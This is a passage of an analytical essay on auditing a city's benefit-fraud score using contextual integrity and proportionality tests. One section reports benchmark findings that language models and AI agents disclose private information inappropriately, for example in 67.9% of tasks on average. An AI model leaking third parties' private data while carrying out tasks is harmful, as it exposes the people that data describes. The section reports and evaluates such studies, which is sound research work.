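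A statute is the easiest source to audit because it has a fixed text, a date and a legislature that is accountable for it. But Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, argue that legal rules are not norms in contextual integrity's sense. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Using statutes as norms also makes the test circular. If the city's by-laws define the norms, every transfer the council authorises is appropriate by definition, and nobody can use the theory to criticise a by-law.

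A professional code can supply a standard that the council did not write. Nissenbaum used one to judge how search engines record people's queries. She took the library as the closest established setting. The Library Bill of Rights, which sets rules of conduct for US librarians, treats borrowing records as strictly confidential, so by this comparison search records deserve the same confidentiality.

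Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, objects that Nissenbaum made two choices here that could have gone the other way. The first was which norm to apply to library records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the USA Patriot Act also governed these records and let librarians pass them to the government. An analyst who took the statute as the prevailing norm would have accepted the state access that Nissenbaum rejected. The second choice was to compare search engines with libraries. Magazines and television news are also public sources of information, but their norm is open access, so the search engines would not have seemed to break any norm if she had compared them with those.

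Where a field has no code, researchers can try to infer norms from what organisations do. *Understanding Privacy Norms through Web Forms* (2024) derives them from the personal information that popular websites request. This avoids hypothetical questions, but it measures what companies collect rather than what they ought to collect. If most benefits offices in a country began using water readings, the method would record the practice as normal, even if every household objected.

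### Asking the public

Surveys can show whether households do object. In a vignette survey, people rate short descriptions of data flows, such as "The water company gives a household's readings to the benefits office because a law requires it." If researchers replace "the benefits office" with "a private landlord" and change nothing else, the change in the average rating measures the effect of the recipient. Four values for each of the five parameters already give 1,024 vignettes, so researchers studying several parameters show each person a random selection and separate the effects statistically.

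Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum surveyed 569 people with such vignettes in 2016. To keep the vignettes readable, they varied only the type of information, who collected it and for what use, and acknowledged that a full test would need all five parameters. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues scaled up the method for household devices in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), varying the device, the recipient and the conditions for sharing. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 people each judged 30 uses of their chatbot data. They rated separately how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, so the researchers could tell disapproval from worry.

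The survey closest to the city's score concerns air passenger screening. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm, Medlar and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland. Each person read about a computer that flags some of 200 passengers as suspicious. Half, chosen at random, read about flights, and the rest read about ferries. The number of false alarms varied at random from 1 to 30, and the number of real criminals from 0 to 4. Respondents then chose whether to prioritize finding criminals or protecting the privacy of innocent passengers.

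The researchers turned each answer into a range. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose security would presumably accept more than 10, and someone who chose privacy would accept fewer. From these ranges, they estimated that the public would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers (12.9%) and 22 per 200 ferry passengers (11.1%). The difference is small but statistically significant, and it fits the theory because only the setting changed.

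The limits are less reliable. Nobody saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate for flights is near the edge of the range tested. The scenario also assumed that police checks always clear innocent people. The most serious problem is that the number of criminals caught had no detectable effect on the answers. People who were weighing gains against harms should accept more false alarms from a system that catches four criminals than from one that catches none. The respondents may instead have expressed a general attitude to security, or to the Finnish authorities, whom the public trusts unusually highly.

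### What a majority can justify

The city flags 8% of its honest recipients, which is below both Finnish limits, but that would be a poor defence of the score. A benefit investigation differs from a check at an airport. Wernick and colleagues also suspect that people discount privacy harms they expect to happen to others, and most residents of the city do not receive benefits, so they may discount the harm to those who do.

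Suppose the city surveys 1,000 residents, including 60 benefit recipients, and 700 of them accept the use of water readings. The 700 might include 688 of the 940 other residents but only 12 of the recipients. If all 60 recipients had refused, overall support would still have been 69%. The city should therefore report the recipients' answers separately, and survey more than 60 of them. Averages can also obscure differences between other groups. Gajavalli and colleagues surveyed students and found that women, older participants and non-white participants were generally more concerned about harms from AI inferences.

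A majority view is good evidence of what people expect. Such evidence could have been used to test the Bundesgerichtshof's assumption that mobile phone customers can reasonably expect their provider to report them to SCHUFA. It can also show that a law no longer matches the expectations of the people it covers. But a majority view can't establish that a burden on a minority is fair, and Nissenbaum warns that norms may reflect the "oppressive victories of some interests over others".

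Popular disapproval does not settle what the norms are either. US physicians must report certain diseases to the authorities, and patients may well dislike this. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu still consider the reporting appropriate because it serves public health, one of the purposes of medicine.

### Asking a language model

A language model can rate thousands of flows far more cheaply than a survey can, but its ratings are usually a substitute for one of the other sources. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah et al., 2023) asked models how much people would agree that a scenario met their privacy expectations, so the models were predicting survey answers.

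Other benchmarks take their correct answers from the law. According to Thornton and colleagues, GoldCoin generates cases from provisions of HIPAA, and PrivaCI-Bench uses information flows from real court decisions. A model with a perfect score on either would agree with the law, including any part that breaches a social norm. Models still fall short of that. Even the most accurate one in Thornton and colleagues' own test would have permitted over half of the prohibited disclosures.

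Earlier models often disclosed private information when acting on it. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 revealed such information inappropriately about 39% of the time in 2023, and that leading models did so in over a quarter of interactions in a 2024 test. The benchmark itself has 97 scenarios in which data about one person also reveal something about others, as a group photo does. Five of the eight models tested scored below 77% on judging whether sharing was appropriate. The correct answer was always "no", so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. All eight were older open models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1), and the larger ones did better, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

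A fairer test includes flows that ought to happen. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, had two language models hold a conversation in which one sought the other's private information. They varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the person asking was entitled to it:

| Who asks for an online shopper's home address? | Is the address needed? | Is this the right recipient? | Correct response |
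|---|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, while discussing laptops | No | No | Withhold |
| A courier's employee, in the same discussion | No | Only in another setting | Withhold |
| The shop's marketing team, after a purchase | Yes | No | Withhold |
| The shop's delivery team, after a purchase | Yes | Yes | Share |

In the baseline runs, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model holding the information always withheld it in the first kind of case and always shared it in the last. It made the most mistakes in the third kind, where the information was needed but would go to the wrong recipient. A model holding the city's scores could make the same mistake if a landlord truthfully said that the housing office needed a tenant's score to complete an application.

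A model that judges information flows well in a questionnaire may still leak information when it carries out a task. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 AI agents on 117 office and household tasks, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also included personal items. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, although Gemini was best at including everything the task required. Goel and Gurevych selected scenarios that tempt agents to overshare, so the figures are better for ranking agents than for predicting everyday leaks. Three simple interventions reduced the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agents attempted the task.

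Wording can also change a model's verdict. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that models rate the same flow differently when someone paraphrases the question or reorders the rating scale, and that models often favor an option because of its position in the list. Hussain and colleagues phrased each question five ways and still found that answers to questions about the other people in the data were highly sensitive to phrasing. Setting a model to repeat its answer to an identical prompt hides this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

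A better precaution is to vary the wording and the order of the options, and accept a verdict only if a large majority of the answers agree. If the city asked ten versions of a question about the housing office and got six approvals and four refusals, the result would be undetermined. Even ten approvals would only be a prediction of what some other source would say. The council could reasonably use a model to find doubtful flows, but it would then have to judge them itself.

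### Is contextual integrity conservative?

Contextual integrity starts by comparing a new information flow with established practice, and critics say this ties it to the status quo. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, calls the approach inherently conservative. As Prégent summarises the debate, van de Poel worries about technology that reinforces old injustices. The legal scholar Lisa Austin similarly argued in 2003 that the theory can no longer explain what is wrong with public surveillance once a society is used to it.

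Gajavalli and colleagues offer the example of people who post photos online, as is now normal, and later find that someone has used AI to turn the photos into fake pornography. The example is weaker than it looks, because the fact that people normally post photos doesn't make it normal to turn them into pornography. Austin's point is harder to answer. The theory would initially protect the city's recipients from a new score, but after 15 years of use, the score would be the established practice and the theory would then favor it.

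Nissenbaum replies that established norms get only the benefit of the doubt. Engelmann and Nissenbaum hold that a norm is legitimate insofar as it supports the ends, purposes and values of its context, and illegitimate insofar as it undermines them. They apply the same standard to flows that no norm covers yet. Shvartzshnaider and colleagues note that a new norm can replace an old one if it serves those ends better.

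This answers the complaint that the theory blocks useful change. It is less effective against bad practices that are already established, because the analysis normally begins when something departs from the old norm. An auditor can still examine an old norm, but the procedure doesn't prompt it. The city could fix this by reviewing its norms at set intervals, whether or not any data flow has changed.

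Prégent would go further and not apply contextual integrity to new technologies that overturn the norms and values of a setting until new norms and values have settled. This would seriously limit the theory's use for inventions on the scale of the World Wide Web. A fraud score probably doesn't cause that kind of upheaval, since benefits offices have long checked claims and people have fairly settled expectations about how they do it.

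### The second stage is a kind of balancing

When a new flow breaks a norm, the analyst goes on to judge whether it is legitimate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu describe three levels of analysis, which for the city's water readings might look like this:

1. Interests: taxpayers gain if the readings expose more fraud, while recipients lose privacy and some honest ones face an investigation.
2. General values, such as fairness and the rule of law: single parents may bear most of the errors, and the city may have no law that permits the transfer.
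3. The purposes of the setting: benefits exist to support people in need, and some of them may stop claiming if they fear that the city is watching their taps.

The first two levels require much the same evidence and judgments as the balancing step of proportionality. Benthall and Cummings (2024) explain in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* that norms serve the purpose of a context by balancing the goals of the parties in it, such as doctors, patients and insurers.

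The second stage therefore has the same difficulties as balancing, including the lack of a common unit for unlike values. Prégent illustrates this with US health care. Nissenbaum says its values are relieving suffering, curing illness and promoting health. Someone else could conclude from how the system works that market values dominate, such as bringing drugs to patients quickly. A transfer of patient records to a drug company might fail under the first set of values and pass under the second. Choosing the values of a context has the same effect as choosing the grades in Alexy's weight formula, and whoever chooses them needs to give reasons.

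The two tests still complement each other. Proportionality has no direct equivalent of the third level, so a lawyer could overlook the people who stop claiming. Contextual integrity has no necessity step, so an analyst could approve the water readings because they expose fraud and not notice that the city's smaller model finds nearly as many fraudsters without them. An auditor can avoid this mistake by looking for milder alternatives before anyone weighs the interests.

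In *Taking proportionality seriously*, Guinchard (2018) proposes combining the two tests in EU data protection law by formally analyzing the context and the data flows before weighing the interests. Critics had complained that the EU Court of Justice balanced interests it had not properly identified. For example, in its 2014 *Google Spain* ruling on links in search results, the court mentioned internet users' "legitimate interest" in finding information but did not identify this as their freedom of expression and information.

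An earlier dispute shows how much the context can matter. The EU courts had to decide whether publishing the names of company representatives at a meeting interfered with their privacy. As Guinchard recounts, they received or gave three different answers:

- The General Court saw no interference, because the representatives had attended as part of their work.
- The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, saw a possible interference but thought the context and the aim of transparency justified it.
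- The Court of Justice found an interference without referring to context, and reached a different outcome from its adviser.

A written analysis of the context would not have forced them to agree, but it would have made the source of their disagreement plain.

### Using only part of the theory

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's main complaint is that technical work often borrows the name of contextual integrity and its five parameters but leaves out the rest. They examined nine works on language models:

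| Requirement of the theory | Works that met it |
|---|---|
| Treat privacy as appropriate flow, rather than as secrecy or data minimisation | 1 of 9 |
| Judge flows by the norms of a social context | 0 of 9 |
| State all five parameters | 7 of 9 |
| Assess whether the norms are legitimate | 0 of 9 |

The most damaging result is in the last row: none of the nine mentioned the legitimacy stage. A developer who reads that a model "respects contextual integrity" could easily believe that someone had examined whether its rules are ethical.

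The second row partly reflects a very strict standard. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept neither statutes nor survey results as norms, and suggest that agreeing on norms may take deliberation among groups such as researchers, officials and industry professionals. Few software projects could organise that. Even the rules for education that Shvartzshnaider helped to derive from a survey in 2016 would probably fail this standard. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu's examples of participants also leave out the people the information describes. Gajavalli and colleagues surveyed students because predictions about dropouts and job candidates would affect them, and the city has the same reason to consult benefit recipients.

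The case for using only part of contextual integrity is good, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu concede much of it. They accept that the framework can help to check legal compliance or measure preferences, if researchers do not claim to have protected privacy in the theory's full sense. Wernick and colleagues meet this condition by stating that they use the theory only to describe expectations.

A test that at least distinguishes a doctor from an employer is also better than the usual alternative, which is to apply one method to every use. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models. More than three-quarters of them proposed one method for every use, and all 11 public tools it found took the same approach.

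For the city, the condition affects how an auditor words the result. Records can support the claim that "the logged transfers followed the norms that the council adopted on 3 March." The claim that "the score respects privacy" also depends on whether those norms are legitimate. The auditor can check whether the council consulted recipients, considered all three levels and published its reasons, but the council has to defend the norms themselves.

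## What would an audit of one score look like?

An auditor of the fictional city's fraud score can borrow from several published procedures. These all develop the proportionality test but aren't built on contextual integrity, so the auditor has to add the checks on information flows.

### The procedures on offer

The EDPS wrote its guidelines for EU lawmakers, as a kind of data protection impact assessment for a proposed law. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), written for CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, presents a framework for British intelligence and police agencies that run automated analysis on data they already hold. ForHumanity, a charity, offers a Necessity Assessment, and *Proportionality Study* (Chung and Crafer, 2025) describes the companion procedure. The Council of Europe, the human rights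 organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, describes its HUDERIA method in *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026).

| Procedure | What it asks for | Who answers | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPS guidelines | A necessity test, then the importance of the aim, the seriousness of the intrusion and the balance between them | The lawmakers who propose the measure | Go or no go, with a written report |
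| CETaS framework | Answers to six groups of questions: datasets, results, human inspection, tool design, data management, and deadlines and resources | The agency's own staff | No verdict, but riskier proposals get more internal scrutiny |
| ForHumanity's Necessity Assessment | Four steps, repeated in five phases from design to decommissioning | An internal risk committee, with signatures from the ethics committee and top management | Pass, fail or conditional in each phase |
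| ForHumanity's Proportionality Study | Legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing | An internal ethics committee | Proportionate or not, with reasons |
| HUDERIA | Risk factors, the views of affected people, the severity and probability of harm, and a plan to reduce it | The authority or project team | A decision on whether to go ahead, and a mitigation plan |

In every case, the people who answer the questions work for the organisation that wants the measure. An outsider's verdict is therefore valuable, but the procedures differ in how much information they give an outsider.

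In 2018 the European Commission proposed putting a facial image and two fingerprints on identity cards. The EDPS read the accompanying impact assessment and concluded that it did not appear to support that choice, but lawmakers made fingerprints compulsory anyway. Under the EDPS guidelines, lawmakers should write a report on the proportionality test and keep the documents behind it, which makes an assessment easier to dispute. The guidelines also warn that it is difficult, if not impossible, to establish proportionality when the benefits of a measure are known and its costs are not, or the reverse, so an auditor would call the result in such cases undetermined.

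Janjeva and colleagues deliberately avoid a verdict of "proportionate" or "not proportionate". Their 14 interviewees came from government, law enforcement and legal practice, and some feared that numbers would create "false confidence" in borderline cases. Without an overall verdict, an outsider can dispute only the individual answers. With intelligence data, that outsider will usually be an official oversight body. The questions are still useful for the city. One is whether staff can realistically inspect everything the software sends them, which here means 904 files.

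ForHumanity's procedures are closest to an audit. Two auditors should agree on whether the risk committee logged the alternatives it rejected and whether the right people signed. They could easily disagree about the content. The Necessity Assessment rules out mere convenience or cost-effectiveness as a reason for choosing a more complex technical solution. But in Chung and Crafer's worked example, a city planning facial recognition in 15 parks may argue that more police patrols would be too expensive. The rule and the example don't strictly conflict, because they concern slightly different choices. Still, a city that replaces caseworkers with a score to save money could fail with an auditor who follows the rule and pass with one who follows the example.

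ForHumanity's certificates are binary, yet Chung and Crafer reject a purely numerical test of proportionality because a system can pass it and still do disproportionate harm. An auditor can certify that the ethics committee carried out and documented the study, but people can still dispute whether the committee judged well.

HUDERIA leaves the most room for different verdicts. It is not binding, its users may reorder or skip steps, and its supporting materials set no minimum standards. Each team also chooses how to combine the severity and probability of a harm, so the difficulties with risk matrices apply too. Its best feature is a set of "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all, including whether existing methods would solve the problem better and how much risk AI would add.

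### How such checks work in practice

The best evidence on how assessments work comes from related schemes. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission and publish a bias audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this the first such law in the world and notes that the audits measure only one kind of bias, for race and gender. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, whereas the city's own department had found one.

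Some of those 17 may turn out not to be breaches. But two public bodies reached very different results about the same companies, although the law requires something much simpler than a balancing judgment. A second review of a sample of cases is therefore worth paying for, even when the rule looks mechanical.

Self-assessments are often insufficient because of gaps in knowledge and the potential for minimal compliance, according to Riehle's summary, on the legal website eucrim, of findings by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The agency interviewed 38 suppliers, users and experts in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. It found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically (FRA, 2025). FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial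 intelligence* (2025) adds that awareness of the different rights affected "remains low". Interviews with 38 people can't show how common these problems are, but such problems could let an organisation complete every form and still miss a serious harm.

Independent audits of systems in use remain rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), one of the few, audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions. It compares groups at successive stages of recruitment and over time, so it can detect disparities that arise after the software is used.

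### The city's results

Suppose the city council adopted its pass marks on 3 March, before anyone ran the tests. The auditor has access to the outcomes, both models and the log of transfers to the housing office, and reports on day 25 of that log.

| Constraint | Evidence | Pass mark | Who set it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability: the score finds more fraud than caseworkers do | Outcomes of 904 checks chosen by the score and 904 chosen by caseworkers | More cases, with 95% confidence | Council | **Met:** 120 cases against 90 |
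| Suitability: enough investigations find fraud | Outcomes of all investigations | At least 10% | Council | **Met:** 13% |
| Suitability: the score catches most fraudsters | Random checks of 500 people it did not flag | At least 50%, with 95% confidence | Council | **Undetermined:** the rate could be anywhere from 39% to 86% |
| Necessity: no less intrusive model works nearly as well | Results of the smaller model, which uses no water or appointment data | No such model finds 95% as many fraudsters | Council | **Not met:** the smaller model finds 114, exactly 95% |
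| Balancing: the gain justifies the harm | The council's recorded grades and reasons | Weight formula below 1 on all three scales to pass, above 1 on all three to fail | Council | **Undetermined:** the results are 1, 1.33 and 0.67 |
| Housing office norm: staff send only confirmed, current scores and tell the person within 14 days | Transfer log, confirmations and letters | No breaches | Council | **Not met:** Ben's new score was unconfirmed; Carla's and David's cases are still open |
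| Purpose limitation: benefit checks are compatible with the reason for collecting water readings | The supplier's stated purpose, any law on reuse and the city's reasons | A recorded and reasoned finding of compatibility | Council, applying the GDPR | **Undetermined:** the city has made no finding |

The first result is closer than it looks. If the two lists of 904 people are separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 57 extra cases. If the council had required at least 20 extra cases, the result would have been undetermined.

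Some of the 120 cases may also be honest mistakes that investigators recorded as fraud. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests that a benefit can still count if the evidence for it does not depend on the disputed label. By that standard, the city could count the overpayments it stopped as a benefit, but not as evidence that the people involved were dishonest.

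The city could fix the failed necessity check by switching to the smaller model. That would also resolve the water-readings row, because the city would stop collecting them for the score. But the EDPS tells lawmakers to repeat both the necessity and the proportionality test after such a change, and the city should do the same. The smaller model flags 898 people, and 114 of them are fraudsters, only 24 more than the caseworkers found in 904 checks. The confidence interval for that difference now runs from about 2 fewer to 50 more, so the first suitability result changes from met to undetermined. The city would need more checks to find out whether the less intrusive model is worth using.

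The council would also have to regrade the interference. If it fell from moderate to light and the other grades stayed the same, the weight formula would give 0.5, 0.67 and 0.22, and the balancing row would pass on every scale. But the smaller model wrongly flags 784 people, as many as the original, so the council would need a good reason to call the interference light.

The fourth column shows that the council set nearly every pass mark. This weakens the whole audit, because the council also gains from any money the score saves. An auditor can't correct a lenient mark, but can report it beside the marks that other cities use and record whether benefit recipients had a say in setting it.

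### Combining the results

Passing some rows does not make up for failing others. The EDPS requires a measure to be both necessary and proportionate, and ForHumanity likewise holds that no amount of proportionality can justify an unnecessary system. The results therefore combine as follows:

1. If any required constraint is not met, the score fails in its present form.
2. If none has failed but at least one is undetermined, the overall result is undetermined.
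3. The score passes only if every constraint is met.

The city's score fails under the first rule, and the remedy depends on which constraint failed. The necessity failure is in the model's design, so the city should replace or withdraw the model. The housing office failure involves one known transfer, so that office should delete Ben's score, and the benefits office should block any transfer without a current confirmation. If half the transfers were like Ben's, the city should suspend the whole exchange until it has fixed the procedure.

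The same rules apply to both tests, except that a failure has different consequences. A measure that fails proportionality is unlawful wherever the law requires proportionality. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a breach of an informational norm is only a provisional finding, because the norm may be bad. The breach is conclusive if the norm is also a legal rule, such as purpose limitation, or if the council has made it binding. The housing office norm is binding in the city, so nobody can excuse Ben's transfer by arguing that the score is useful.

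A data flow can respect every norm while the measure is disproportionate. Suppose the benefits office records missed appointments, as it always has, and stops a person's benefits for a year after the second one. The data never leave the office, and everyone expects the office to keep them, but the penalty is far too harsh. The city should change the penalty and can leave the flow alone, since deleting the records would only make the office harder to run.

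In the reverse case, the flow breaks a norm but the measure looks proportionate. Suppose the water readings had helped the city find 60 more fraudsters and there was no milder way to find them. The city should still suspend the flow while someone with authority carries out the theory's later stage. If that review favors the flow, the council can publish a new norm and apply it to readings taken after households have learned of it. The auditor then tests the flow against the new norm.

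Under the GDPR, a necessary and proportionate law can permit a reuse of data that would otherwise be incompatible. A lawyer might therefore object that this gives contextual integrity too much weight, since proportionality seems able to override it. But a legislature has to pass that law, and the benefits office cannot give itself the same permission by producing good detection figures.

Courts do not always keep the two tests separate. In the SyRI case, the Hague court discussed transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation while deciding whether the system was "necessary in a democratic society", as *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains. A judge could likewise treat the city's water readings as another reason why the measure is disproportionate. The auditor should therefore record the problem once and note that it matters to both tests. Separating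 the tests is still useful because they lead to different repairs.

### Four ways an audit fails

The auditor should receive the pass marks before the tests begin, because an official who had seen the smaller model's results could save the original score by cutting the tolerance from 5% to 4%. The auditor can then compare the date of the council's decision with the date on which the software first produced results. If a mark was set after the results, the city may use it only on new data, and the old result stays undetermined. The EDPS asks for objectives that are specific, measurable and tied to a date, which makes a late change easier to notice. For example, a change to "find more fraud than caseworkers in 904 checks by 31 December" would be easier to spot than a change in what "reduce fraud" means.

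The list of alternatives can be too narrow. An organisation could fill ForHumanity's table of rejected alternatives with three poor models and thoroughly document why each is poor. Chung and Crafer's park example has a better list because it includes lighting, patrols and community programs as well as other cameras. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* calls for comparing courses of action that are practicable in the actual setting, which rules out both weak and imaginary alternatives.

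The remedy is a minimum list that the office running the score cannot shorten. For the city, it should contain:

- no score at all;
- the caseworkers' existing method;
- random selection;
- a model with less data;
- at least one proposal from outside the city government.

If the city leaves out a plausible alternative or refuses to test it, the auditor should mark necessity as undetermined, no matter how well the score performs against the other alternatives.

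*Drift after approval.* A score can get worse without any change to its code when the people it scores change. Suppose the number of fraudsters in the city doubles to 400, and the score still flags 120 of them along with 784 honest people. The share of investigations that find fraud stays at 13%, so the monthly report looks the same, but the score now catches 30% of fraudsters instead of 60%. The remedy is to keep checking a random sample of unflagged people for as long as the score is in use.

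The city also needs to know when to repeat the whole audit. ForHumanity requires a review at least once a year, and sooner if the system's performance approaches that of an alternative the organisation rejected. The caseworkers found 90 cases, so the city should repeat the necessity test if the number found using the score falls from 120 to 95. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) also lists a change of provider or context as a reason for an update, and recommends tracking complaints and workload as well as errors. The EDPS suggests sunset clauses, under which a measure lapses unless lawmakers renew it. These are a stronger safeguard because they take effect even if everyone forgets to review the score.

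Drift can also come from other systems. Janjeva and colleagues recommend mapping how automated systems feed into one another, because several modest intrusions can add up to a serious one. If the housing office built its own risk score from the city's fraud score, the benefits office could truthfully report that its own use of the score had not changed. A register of every system that receives the score would show the auditor the new use.

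An audit needs evidence beyond a completed form, which proves only that someone filled it in. Part of ForHumanity's draft template already contains answers, apparently left over from a system for customers with unpaid bills, and lists "payment history, outstanding balances" among the data required. Staff in a hurry could sign the form without noticing that it described a different system. Writing down a problem doesn't solve it either. Janjeva and colleagues recount that the UK's Investigatory Powers Tribunal warned that labelling unlawful data handling a "high legal risk" could not excuse the breach.

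The auditor should trace important claims to records that the organisation did not prepare for the audit. If the city states that a caseworker reviews every flagged file, the auditor should choose 50 of those files at random and look for the time the caseworker opened each one, the documents they read and the reason they gave. The auditor should also recalculate the main figures from individual outcomes. If the city can supply only its own totals, the auditor can report what the city claims, but the result is undetermined.
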